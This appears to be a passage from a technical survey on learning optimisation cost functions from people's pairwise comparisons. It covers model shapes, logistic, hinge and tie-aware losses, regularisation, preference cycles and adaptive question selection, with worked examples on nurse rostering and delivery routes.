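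Scoring each solution separately removes all three problems. Köppel et al. (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, prove that a shared network followed by a subtraction gives answers that reverse when the two solutions are swapped and never form a cycle, whatever the weights. This is because numbers have an order. If c(A) is below c(B) and c(B) is below c(C), then c(A) is below c(C).

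A model that scores each solution cannot represent preferences that really are cyclic. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that does not score single items and can therefore learn cycles, which may be useful for some voting rules. This ability is of little use in optimisation, because a cycle has no best member and something has to break it before anyone can choose a roster.

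### From backgammon to web search

The idea of scoring each item with shared weights goes back to 1989, when Tesauro applied it to backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. An earlier network had learned from numerical scores for individual moves, but experts do not naturally think in such scores. Tesauro instead used records of 400 games in which he had played both sides, and treated each move he chose as better than the alternatives. He saw that an ordinary network could give inconsistent preferences when the two positions were swapped, or produce cycles of preferences, so he split the network into two mirror-image halves, each evaluating one board position. He noted that a program needs to store only one half.

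In the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose the same move as Tesauro 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the old one, and it used about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It also won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, up from 59%. Training on comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because Tesauro had also changed how the network represented the board, and the old training scores were noisy. To his surprise, hidden layers did not help, and the successful network was a weighted sum of 289 inputs.

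The name "Siamese" comes from work on signature verification. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) trained two identical sub-networks, joined at their outputs, to tell genuine signatures from forgeries. The joint measured how similar two signatures were, not which was better. After training, only one sub-network was needed to process a new signature.

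In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) combined shared weights with the logistic formula to build RankNet, a system for ordering web search results. They trained it on pairs of documents but had it score documents one at a time, because evaluating pairs would have been too slow for a search engine. According to *RankNet*, Burges's retrospective for Microsoft, the company's previous system could learn only weighted sums and took several days to train on a cluster of computers. RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine and gave more relevant results. Microsoft later replaced it with large collections of decision trees, which were more accurate and faster to train.

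### What a model can express and what a solver can handle

For optimisation, the important property of a model's shape is whether it is *convex*. A cost function is convex if the cost of a weighted average of any two solutions is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. If the constraints also allow every weighted average of two allowed solutions, a solver that keeps moving downhill on a convex function cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum.

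| Model | What it can express | What the solver has to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | A fixed rate of exchange between features | A linear function, if the features are linear in the decisions |
| Convex quadratic | Penalties that grow faster and faster, and some interactions | A function that standard quadratic solvers accept |
| Input-convex network | Almost any convex preference | In general, a nonlinear function that is hard to combine with yes-or-no decisions |
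| Decision tree | Thresholds and combinations of thresholds | A separate problem for each group of solutions |
| Gaussian process | Almost any smooth preference | A function with many valleys |
| Unrestricted network | Almost any preference | A function with many valleys |

Weighted sums are the easiest to solve and explain, but they cannot represent a preference for balance. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (Li, Lai and Yao, 2022) gives a small example of this, although it uses the example to illustrate successful training. A simulated decision-maker judges each solution by the largest of its three costs, so the best of four solutions has three costs of 0.167 and the worst has costs of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. A network without a hidden layer learned the utility weights −2.85, 2.52 and 2.74 from three comparisons and ranked all four solutions correctly.

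However, two of the weights are positive, so the learned utility rises with the second and third costs. A solution with costs of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05 is as bad as the worst of the four, but its learned utility is 1.00. A solver would therefore choose it over the best of the four, whose utility is only 0.40.

Forcing every weight to have the right sign would prevent this mistake, but weighted sums would still have a more basic limit. The costs in each of these solutions add up to about 0.5. Among solutions with the same total, at least one that puts all of its cost in one place always does at least as well on a weighted sum as the balanced solution. Li and colleagues used a network with a hidden layer in their experiments.

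Another remedy is to add a feature. In the ward example, the planner could include the largest number of broken weekends any one nurse has. The solver can handle this by minimising one extra variable that must be at least as large as each nurse's count. The cost is still a weighted sum, and it now penalises the roster that gives three nurses four broken weekends each.

Gaussian processes do not require anyone to think of the right feature in advance, and they give the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps in choosing questions. But the resulting cost function can have many local minima, so Gaussian processes suit problems with a few continuous settings, or a fixed pool of candidates, better than problems with hundreds of yes-or-no decisions. They also become slow with large data sets, though a few hundred comparisons are not usually a problem. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*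 notes that the standard calculation takes cubic time, so doubling the number of data points makes it take about eight times as long. The paper proposes a Siamese network as a faster substitute and reports competitive accuracy on two standard data sets.

Networks can also be used to estimate the uncertainty in a score. Huang and colleagues give each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single value, so the network produces a range of plausible scores for each solution.

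Decision trees are good at representing thresholds. *DT-PBO* builds a tree from questions such as "does any nurse have more than two broken weekends?" It tests each question on the pairs in which the answer differs between the two rosters, and chooses the one whose answer most consistently separates winners from losers. That question splits the rosters into two groups, and the method repeats the process within each. It then uses all the comparisons to estimate one score for each final group. With simulated preferences on eight test functions, this found good solutions about as quickly as Gaussian processes did, and the resulting trees are small enough for people to read.

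A solver could take the group with the best score, add its thresholds as constraints and look for a feasible roster, moving on to the next group if there is none. But every roster in a group has the same score, so the solver needs another criterion to choose among them.

*Input-convex networks* restrict the signs of some weights so that the output is always a convex function of the solution. Masti and colleagues decided against them for the hospital problem because it includes yes-or-no decisions about opening temporary facilities. They write that solvers that combine such decisions with general nonlinear functions are "rare and often unreliable". The objection is weaker for input-convex networks built from straight-line pieces, because a linear program can represent these networks with extra variables.

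An unrestricted network can approximate nearly any preference, but minimising it exactly requires encoding its units as solver constraints. Evolutionary search, which Li and colleagues used, doesn't need this encoding. It only needs a score for each candidate it tries, so it can work with any model in the table, but it cannot prove how close its answer is to the best one.

### A network that outputs a quadratic cost

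Masti and colleagues wanted the flexibility of a network and a cost that ordinary solvers accept. In their design, the network never receives the plan at all. It takes only the context z, and it outputs a matrix S(z) and a vector q(z). These define the cost of a plan x, which is written as a list of its decision variables:

c(x, z) = ½ xᵀ S(z) S(z)ᵀ x + q(z)ᵀ x.

The vector q gives each variable a linear weight. The matrix H = SSᵀ adds penalties on squares and products of variables, so the effect of sending more patients to one hospital on the cost function can depend on how many go to another. For each comparison, the program computes H and q once from the shared context, evaluates the formula for both plans, and trains the network on the difference. The network can depend on the context in arbitrarily complicated ways, because the context is fixed before the solver runs and the solver receives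 only a quadratic function.

The network outputs S instead of H because not every matrix gives a convex cost. For example, if H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), then increasing the first variable by 1 and reducing the second by 1 gives a curvature of 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2. The cost bends downwards in that direction, and a solver could be drawn to an extreme plan or stop in the wrong valley. When H = SSᵀ, the curvature in any direction v is

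vᵀSSᵀv = (Sᵀv)ᵀ(Sᵀv) = ‖Sᵀv‖²,

which is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. It follows that the cost of a plan halfway between plans A and B is below the average of their costs by exactly ⅛‖Sᵀ(A − B)‖², or equal to it if that quantity is zero. This holds for any S, so the cost is convex at every stage of training.

The size of the matrix is a problem, however. The hospital plan has 216 variables, so H has 216 × 216 = 46,656 entries. Masti and colleagues reduced this number with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. They applied it to the pool of feasible plans and kept 30 directions, a number they chose by trial to balance speed and accuracy. Each plan then becomes a list of 30 numbers,

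y = Wᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the average plan and the columns of W are the 30 directions. A quadratic in y needs a matrix of only 30 × 30 = 900 entries.

Compression also greatly reduces the number of weights. The last hidden layer has 20 units, so each output needs 20 weights and a constant. If S is square, the final layer would need about 984,000 weights and constants without compression, and about 19,500 with it. Even 19,500 is far more than the 448 to 1,344 comparisons in the experiments, which is one reason the training also penalises large weights.

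The compression applies only during training. Afterwards, the program converts the learned cost back to the original 216 variables with

H_x = W H_y Wᵀ and q_x = W q_y − H_x μ,

where H_y and q_y are the matrix and vector learned for y. The converted cost is still convex, since H_x is (WS)(WS)ᵀ. The solver therefore still works with complete plans under the original constraints.

Compression limits what the cost can measure. The solver can change a plan along the other 186 directions without affecting its learned cost. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the pool varies most, but people may care about something that hardly varies in the pool. For example, if nearly every plan in the pool sends patients from a small rural county to the same nearby hospital, the learned cost may hardly change when a plan sends them far away instead.

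Convexity also rules out some preferences. Suppose people would accept sending all of a county's patients to hospital 1, or all to hospital 2, but dislike splitting them because it separates families. No convex cost can represent this, because under a convex cost a half-and-half plan can never cost more than the average of the two extremes. The restriction matters less for variables that are always 0 or 1. Such a variable equals its own square, so any quadratic cost over these variables can be made convex without changing the cost of any allowed plan.

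### How simple the model can be

People answer only tens or hundreds of questions, which favours models with few weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for simplicity. Suppose we know only that people's preferences are *monotone*, meaning that an improvement on any criterion never makes an outcome worse. Proposition 1 of the paper states that finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two such people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

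The proof uses outcomes that do equally well on half of the criteria and score zero on the rest. With six criteria there are 20 such outcomes, and with twenty there are 184,756. Each person finds some of them acceptable and everything else worthless. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every criterion, so knowing that someone accepts one reveals nothing about the others. The best compromise is an outcome that both people accept, if there is one. Finding it means checking whether two lists have an entry in common, and earlier work had shown that this takes communication proportional to the length of the lists. A comparison with three possible answers ("A", "B" or "too close to call") conveys at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions must also grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

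This is a worst-case result, which requires finding the exact best outcome and allows preferences far more erratic than most people's. A slightly shorter journey, for example, rarely turns a worthless plan into a perfect one. The result shows that monotonicity alone is too weak an assumption to learn from, but restrictions other than linearity, such as smoothness, could also make learning feasible.

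Zilberstein and colleagues also tested linear utilities on real people. They asked 26 volunteers from academic communities to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system on six criteria, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. After about 40 questions per person, the fitted weights predicted 80% of each person's clear preferences on ten further random pairs.

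The researchers compared the weighted sum with language models for the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in writing. The language models received these people's answers and explanations. The weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language-model method 79.2%, a difference of four answers out of 130. The language models did not improve on the weighted sum, but the comparison is too small to show that they were worse. The researchers did not compare the weighted sum with a small network or a decision tree trained on the same answers.

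Burges and colleagues show how the amount of data affects the choice between a weighted sum and a network with one hidden layer. They generated artificial items with 50 features, ranked them with a randomly chosen network, and trained both models to recover the ranking. The figures are the share of test pairs that each model put in the right order.

| Training items | Weighted sum | Network with a hidden layer |
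|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| 500 | 88.9% | 88.8% |
| 2,500 | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| 12,500 | 90.1% | 97.7% |

The hidden layer made no difference with 500 items, even though they supplied roughly 10,000 training pairs. With 2,500 items it helped a great deal, because the weighted sum had reached the limit of what it could express. Few studies with human respondents collect 10,000 answers. But these items had 50 features and the training pairs overlapped heavily, so a hidden layer could start to help with much less data for a roster with five features.

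Flexibility did not always help, even with plenty of data. Burges and colleagues instead ranked the items with a random polynomial that included products of two and three features. With 12,500 items, the network reached 69.3% and the weighted sum 69.0%.

Weighted sums are hardest to justify when the planner already knows that preferences have thresholds or interactions. A third broken weekend in a month may be much worse than the second, and an early shift may be harmless on its own but exhausting after a late one. A weighted sum of total weekends and total early shifts misses both effects, however many questions people answer. Some interactive optimisation methods that Li and colleagues review use a *Choquet integral*, which gives weights to groups of criteria as well as single ones. The planner can also add the missing features by hand, counting third weekends and late-to-early changes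 separately. This adds two weights to learn, and the solver still has a linear function to minimise.

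## Training losses

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a cost function fits people's answers, and training changes the weights to reduce this number. Each loss is based on its own assumption about how answers relate to true costs.

### The logistic loss

Suppose a respondent preferred A to B, and write g for c(A) − c(B). If the learned cost has the pair in the right order, g is negative. The Bradley–Terry model gives this answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^g). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms, and maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns maximising into minimising. Each answer then contributes

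L = −log P(A preferred to B) = log(1 + e^g).

This is the *logistic loss*. It is 0.69 if the two costs are equal, 0.05 if A's cost is lower by 3, and 3.05 if A's cost is higher by 3.

The slope of the loss with respect to g is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which is the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. If the cost is a weighted sum w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features, then g = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). A step of size η against the slope therefore changes the weights by

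w ← w − η α (φ(A) − φ(B)), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

This is the rule from the ward example, with α as the error.

### Hinge, probit and perceptron

The *hinge loss* is max(0, c(A) − c(B) + δ). It is zero when c(A) is below c(B) by at least the margin δ, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Masti and colleagues derive it from constraints that require the preferred plan in each pair to have a cost at least δ lower than the other's. Because people are sometimes inconsistent, the method allows each answer a *slack*, an amount by which the difference in cost may fall short of δ. Training minimises the total slack plus a penalty on complicated cost functions. The smallest slack that satisfies a constraint equals the hinge loss. Without the margin, a cost function that gave every plan the same cost would satisfy all the constraints but be useless to a solver.

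The hinge loss is not based on a probability model, so the size of a learned gap does not indicate how often people would choose A. The value of δ has no meaning on its own either. For a weighted sum with a squared penalty on the weights, doubling δ has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the penalty.

Thurstone's normal curve leads to the *probit loss*, −log Φ(c(B) − c(A)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit of cost is the typical random error in a comparison. The logistic and normal curves have almost the same shape in the middle, but the normal curve approaches 0 and 1 faster. If the two are scaled to match and a respondent picks a roster that had a 1 in 22,000 chance under the logistic model, the logistic loss is 10 and the probit loss is about 20. A single careless answer to an obvious question therefore distorts a probit fit more.

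Earlier methods for learning objectives used *perceptron* rules, which move the weights by a fixed amount without estimating a probability. Defresne and colleagues show that, for weighted sums, two perceptron rules and the logistic rule share the update above and differ only in α, which always lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the hinge loss.

| Rule | Loss if A is preferred | Factor α |
|---|---|---|
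| Preference perceptron | g | Always 1 |
| Structured perceptron | max(0, g) | 1 if the order is wrong, otherwise 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, g + δ) | 1 if A is not yet cheaper by δ, otherwise 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^g) | 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) |

The preference perceptron takes a full step after every answer, even one that the model already predicted with confidence. Its loss has no minimum, so repeated passes over the same answers can increase the weights without limit. The structured perceptron takes a step only after a mistake, so it learns nothing from a pair that it ordered correctly by a small margin. Defresne and colleagues describe the logistic rule as a smoothed version of the structured perceptron. It scales each step by a factor that is close to 1 when the model is confident but wrong, one half when the two costs are equal, and close to 0 when the model is confident and right. In their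 simulations, the logistic rule led to better solutions.

### A worked update

Suppose the cost of a delivery route depends on distance and overtime, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Route A is (0.6, 0.2), route B is (0.4, 0.7), and the weights start at (1, 0.2). The costs are

c(A) = 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and c(B) = 0.4 + 0.14 = 0.54,

so B looks slightly better, and the model gives A a probability of 0.475. The dispatcher prefers A. The logistic loss is −log 0.475 = 0.744, the factor α is 0.525, and the difference in features is (0.2, −0.5). A step of size 1 gives

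(1, 0.2) − 0.525 × (0.2, −0.5) = (0.895, 0.4625).

The costs are now 0.63 for A and 0.68 for B, which is the right order. The probability of A has risen to 0.513 and the loss has fallen to 0.667.

The hinge loss with δ = 0.5 starts at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Its factor is 1, so the same step gives weights of (0.8, 0.7) and costs of 0.62 and 0.81. The order is right, but the gap of 0.19 is less than the margin. Two more steps on the same answer give weights of (0.6, 1.2) and then (0.4, 1.7), where the gap of 0.77 exceeds the margin and training stops. The structured perceptron would have stopped after the first step.

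The dispatcher's answer implies only that 0.2 times the weight on distance is less than 0.5 times the weight on overtime, so the ratio of the overtime weight to the distance weight must be above 0.4. The ratio started at 0.2. It is 0.52 after the logistic step, 0.875 after one hinge step and 4.25 after three. All three later ratios fit the answer, and they differ because of the loss and the number of steps. More answers are needed to tell which is closest to the true ratio.

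### What the answers determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what a learner could find out from unlimited data. Comparisons reveal only the order of the solutions if respondents never make mistakes, but when mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency also reveals how far apart the solutions' scores are. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the full set of choice probabilities determines the scores, except for a constant added to all of them.

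That result takes the amount of noise as given. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates respondents with different amounts of noise, and notes that doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in cost. For example, either change would reduce a simulated respondent's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. The learned cost is therefore in units of the respondent's noise.

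Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity in a learned cost function as harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same decision. When a solver minimises the learned cost over a known set of rosters, the function only has to rank the rosters correctly. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the differences in cost also matter. Suppose a planner prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, and must choose between Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z. If the costs of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 10, Y is better, because the gamble has an expected cost of 5.5. If the costs are 1, 9 and 10, the gamble is better, because its expected cost is still 5.5 but Y now costs 9.

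If the cost is known to be a weighted sum, even noiseless answers give more than a ranking of the compared solutions. Each answer bounds the ratio between weights, as in the routing example, and enough varied pairs can narrow that ratio to a small range.

The score differences inferred from noisy answers depend on the assumption that noise is the same for every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention vary between pairs and adds a *default*, a tendency to pick one option regardless of its merits. If people choose A 88% of the time, the score difference could be 2 with full attention, 4 with half attention, or zero if the default alone explains the choices. The paper proves that for any set of scores and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. A larger network or more answers of the same kind cannot resolve this ambiguity.

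Some defaults are easy to measure, however. If respondents tend to pick the first option, a model can add a constant to that option's log-odds, and repeating questions with the options swapped will reveal the constant's size. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this extension, which also represents home advantage in sport.

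### Regularisation

If some set of weights orders every pair correctly, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss. Multiplying those weights by ten multiplies every gap by ten, which makes every answer more probable and lowers the loss. In the routing example, the loss is 0.60 with weights (0.8, 0.7), 0.14 with (8, 7) and almost zero with (80, 70). The weights therefore keep growing for as long as training runs. Scaling does not change which route has the lowest cost, but it pushes all the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so the model appears certain about pairs on which it has little evidence.

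Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 proof that, for a fixed list of items, the estimates are finite only if the items cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. A perfectly consistent respondent always violates this condition, because their favourite item never loses. With a few features and hundreds of noisy answers, contradictions usually keep the weights finite. A network with more weights than answers can often fit every answer, so the problem is common for networks.

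*Regularisation* adds a penalty on large weights, usually (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets its strength. Past some point, increasing the weights raises the penalty more than it improves the fit. This is the same as assuming in advance that weights near zero are more likely.

That assumption can be poor when data are scarce. With the dispatcher's single answer and λ = 0.1, the best weights are (−0.59, 1.49). Distance gets a negative weight because A won despite being longer, so a solver using this cost would favour longer routes. The planner can instead penalise deviation from an initial guess w₀, using (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖². With a guess of (1, 0.2) and the same λ, the best weights are (0.38, 1.75), both positive as they should be. Constraining the weights to be non-negative also prevents the mistake.

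Defresne and colleagues limit the weights by restarting training after each new answer, from initial weights scattered around 1, and making only four passes over the answers so far. For a fixed list, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) slightly changes the table of wins and losses so that finite estimates exist. The strength of any such correction affects the scale of the learned cost, and a planner can choose it by checking which strength gives the best predictions on comparisons left out of training.

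### Ties

If the interface has a "too close to call" button, the loss needs a term for it. Defresne and colleagues ignore such answers and ask another question, which discards the information that the gap is small. A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side:

½ log(1 + e^g) + ½ log(1 + e^(−g)).

This is lowest when g = 0, so it pulls the two costs together. Butler and Whelan note that it is not a proper probability model for three outcomes but can work well if the aim is only to estimate the scores.

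Two older models assign a probability to ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that respondents cannot perceive small differences. In their model, a respondent picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(g + t)) and B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g + t)), and a tie has the remaining probability. Training fits the threshold t along with the weights. Davidson (1970) made the probabilities of A, B and a tie proportional to e^(−c(A)), e^(−c(B)) and ν e^(−(c(A) + c(B))/2), where a larger ν makes ties more likely. In both models the loss is the negative log probability of the respondent's answer, and both reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible.

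*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson's model keeps the odds of A against B the same as in Bradley–Terry, while Rao and Kupper's does not. For the two ward rosters, which have a gap of 1, Rao and Kupper's model with t = 1 predicts 50% for A, 12% for B and 38% ties. With ν chosen to give the same share of ties, Davidson's predicts 45% for A and 17% for B. Among respondents who make a choice, A therefore wins 81% of the time in Rao and Kupper's model and 73% in Davidson's, as in Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper's model fits people who use the button for pairs they would otherwise have guessed at, because their remaining answers are more reliable. A designer can find out which model fits better by asking some of the same questions with and without the button.

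### Slips

The Bradley–Terry model already expects contradictions on close pairs. It does not expect someone to press the wrong button on an easy one. If this happens with a known probability ε, whatever the gap, the training program can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss used in training language models, where ε is usually between 0.05 and 0.2:

[(1 − ε) L(A preferred) − ε L(B preferred)] / (1 − 2ε).

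Averaged over possible slips, this loss equals the loss the intended answers would have given. It is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the denominator is zero and the answers contain no information. Compared with the ordinary logistic loss, the correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the factor α, so α no longer falls to zero when the model is right. The loss for a single answer also has no lower limit, which makes regularisation even more important.

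Another option is to allow for a probability ε that the recorded answer is a slip. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer, the model uses (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) instead. With ε = 0.1, the loss can never exceed 2.3, and a choice that contradicts a very large gap in predicted cost has little effect on training. However, this loss is not convex, so training can stop at a poor solution even when the cost function is a weighted sum.

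Both corrections require a value for ε, but *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses that do not. A loss is *symmetric* if the losses for "A preferred" and "B preferred" always add up to a constant K, as they do for 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). If slips occur at rate ε, the average loss is (1 − 2ε) times the loss without slips, plus εK. The same weights therefore minimise both losses for any ε below one half. But such a loss is not a likelihood, so cost gaps can no longer be interpreted in units of noise.

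### Strength of preference

Respondents can also say how much better one solution is, for example "slightly" or "much". Developers of language models have tried several ways to use such labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three:

- A *margin* version replaces g with g + m in the logistic loss, where m is larger for stronger preferences. Meta tried values from 0 to 3 for Llama 2.
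- A *scaled* version multiplies the loss by a number such as 1, 2 or 3, as if a strong preference were several separate answers.
- A *soft-label* version treats "much better" as, say, a 95% chance of preferring A and "slightly better" as 75%.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) works through examples of how the scaled and margin losses behave. Suppose a person says A is much better than B (m = 3), but the model scores A only 1 higher. The ordinary logistic loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss thus penalises the model heavily for ranking the pair correctly but with too small a gap.

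Afsharrad and colleagues object that somebody has to invent all these numbers, and that none of the three methods is based on a model of how people choose a label. They use an *ordered logit* model instead, which extends Rao and Kupper's threshold to several levels. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better" and "much better" are 0.5 and 2. If A's cost is 1 lower than B's, the respondent says "much better" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 1)) = 27%. The probability of at least "slightly better" is 1 / (1 + e^(0.5 − 1)) = 62%, which leaves 35% for "slightly better" alone. Training learns the thresholds together with the cost function. If the answers are perfectly ordered, the thresholds and costs can both grow without limit, so they also penalise large thresholds.

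The researchers trained three language models to score replies, using two sets of human judgements with seven levels, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, training set and benchmark, so it has an advantage in ordering pairs, but not a reliable one. It was clearly better at predicting the labels. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The best earlier methods reached 16% and 49%, even with thresholds fitted to their finished scores.

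The paper also reports that, compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell by 35% and the average size of the error by 87%. The first figure is more informative because the size of an error depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty on thresholds may have shrunk that scale, which would reduce the average error without improving the ordering.

### When no Bradley–Terry model fits

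Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If a respondent prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1. If the true odds are anything else, no assignment of costs reproduces all three. Preferences that come from independent draws of winners and losers always satisfy this rule, and Pukdee and colleagues also prove that any preferences that satisfy it could have come from such draws. The cost of a solution is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to be drawn as a loser than as a winner.

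Training still returns a cost function when the test fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average logistic loss equals a constant plus a term proportional to the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often respondents compared it. With enough answers, training therefore finds the available model whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities on those pairs. The same holds if the cost function is too simple, such as a weighted sum for someone whose preferences have thresholds. In either case, changing the mix of questions can change the learned cost, even with unlimited answers.

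This can matter a lot when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a nurse judges rosters on overtime, weekends and nights, and usually picks whichever roster is better on two of the three. Roster A ranks first, second and third on these criteria, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two criteria. Suppose the nurse picks the roster that is better on two criteria 80% of the time in each pair.

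If the nurse compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three rosters the same cost. If she compares A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A, the best fit gives A a cost about 1 lower than B's, and B a cost about 1 lower than C's. The model then predicts that she prefers C to A 12% of the time, but she actually does so 80% of the time. If A and B are the rarely compared pair instead, B gets the lowest cost. A solver would therefore choose A in the first case and B in the second, although the nurse's preferences are the same.

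Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with simulated preferences for 16 items. They started from a Bradley–Terry model and shifted the probabilities around cycles, so that each item won some comparisons more often and others less often but kept the same expected number of wins. The altered preferences no longer fit the model exactly, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same because they depend on those expected totals. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 with 128 comparisons to 0.07 with 131,072, about as it did with the unaltered preferences. The predicted probabilities stayed wrong by several percentage points, so scores that settle as comparisons accumulate are not evidence that the model is right.

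Designers can look for cycles by asking about all three pairs in a set of three solutions. A single cycle is weak evidence, since three random answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle that recurs when the same respondent answers the same questions again is stronger evidence. Adding features to the cost function will not remove such a cycle. Showing all three solutions together and asking for the best may help, though a choice among three can introduce the attraction effect.

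### Modelling how people choose

Some of these failures come from the way people compare options, and a more realistic model of choice might recover the underlying preferences. De Peuter and colleagues assume that people have stable preferences but form only noisy impressions of each option's value and of how the options compare on each feature. In their model, a person combines these impressions and chooses the option with the highest expected value. This accounts for the attraction effect, because when a roster is clearly better than a newly added one, the comparison gives the person evidence that it is good.

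Computing the choice probabilities exactly would require averaging over every impression a person might have. De Peuter and colleagues instead train one network to estimate the expected values and a second to predict choices from the options, the preference weights and the amounts of noise. The loss is the negative log of the second network's probability for the choice people made. It has the same form as the logistic loss but uses a different formula for the probability. After fitting, an optimiser needs only the preference weights, because the noise describes the respondent, not the solutions.

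This model predicted held-out answers better than Bradley–Terry on four sets of human choices, about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties, improving the measure of fit by 1% to 6%. A simpler alternative, which lets the weights shift with the average features of the options, did better than this model on districts and cars. A combination of the two was best on every set except cars. The researchers also replayed the choices of 75 people in the property study, giving the models up to 25 answers per person. From the first answer onwards, both this model and the combination predicted the remaining choices better than the other models.

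The model's much closer agreement with separate rankings of voting districts, mentioned earlier, is an average over only six sets of districts. The researchers also found that they had to regularise the parts of the model that describe how people choose, using their own expectations about how much noise is plausible. Otherwise, a flexible model of choice can fit people's answers by attributing them to quirks of perception, and get their preferences wrong.

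The second network also needs many realistic options to train on, and De Peuter and colleagues attribute the weaker result on cars to a shortage of them. A solver could generate such options for rosters or routes.

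## Choosing the next comparison to ask for

Respondents can answer only a limited number of questions, so each answer should provide new information. With randomly chosen pairs, it often doesn't. If roster A has less overtime and fewer broken weekends than roster B, a head nurse will pick A whatever her weights are, so her answer provides no new information. *Adaptive* or *active* methods use the answers so far to choose the next pair.

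Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show how much the choice of pairs can matter when the cost is a weighted sum. If respondents never make mistakes, a program can use randomly drawn pairs to learn to predict answers to further pairs from the same source. In general, though, it cannot recover the weights this way with any practical number of questions, because the source may rarely or never produce a pair that tests the relevant trade-off. A program that chooses its own pairs can recover the weights efficiently, even when the answers are noisy. For optimisation, recovering the weights matters more than predicting those answers, because a solver looks for solutions unlike those in the questions. However, the negative result allows for sources that produce very uninformative pairs. Earlier work had shown that random pairs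 are also enough to recover the weights if they are varied enough and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### How an answer narrows down the weights

In the ward example, an hour of overtime has a weight of 0.5 and a broken weekend has a weight of 1. Only the ratio affects the ranking, so the two weights can be rescaled to add up to one, which gives w = 1/3 for overtime and 1 − w = 2/3 for weekends. At first, the program has no information about w except that it lies between 0 and 1. It can offer the nurse a choice between some extra overtime and some extra broken weekends, with the amounts set so that she would be indifferent if w were at the midpoint of the remaining range.

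| Choice of extra burden | w at which she would be indifferent | Her choice | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or 1 weekend | 1/2 | The hour | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 hours or 1 weekend | 1/4 | The weekend | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5 hours or 3 weekends | 3/8 | The hours | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 11 hours or 5 weekends | 5/16 | The weekends | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink it to a width of about 0.001. If the indifference points of the ten questions instead fall at random between 0 and 1, the remaining range is 0.17 wide on average, and shrinking it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 questions.

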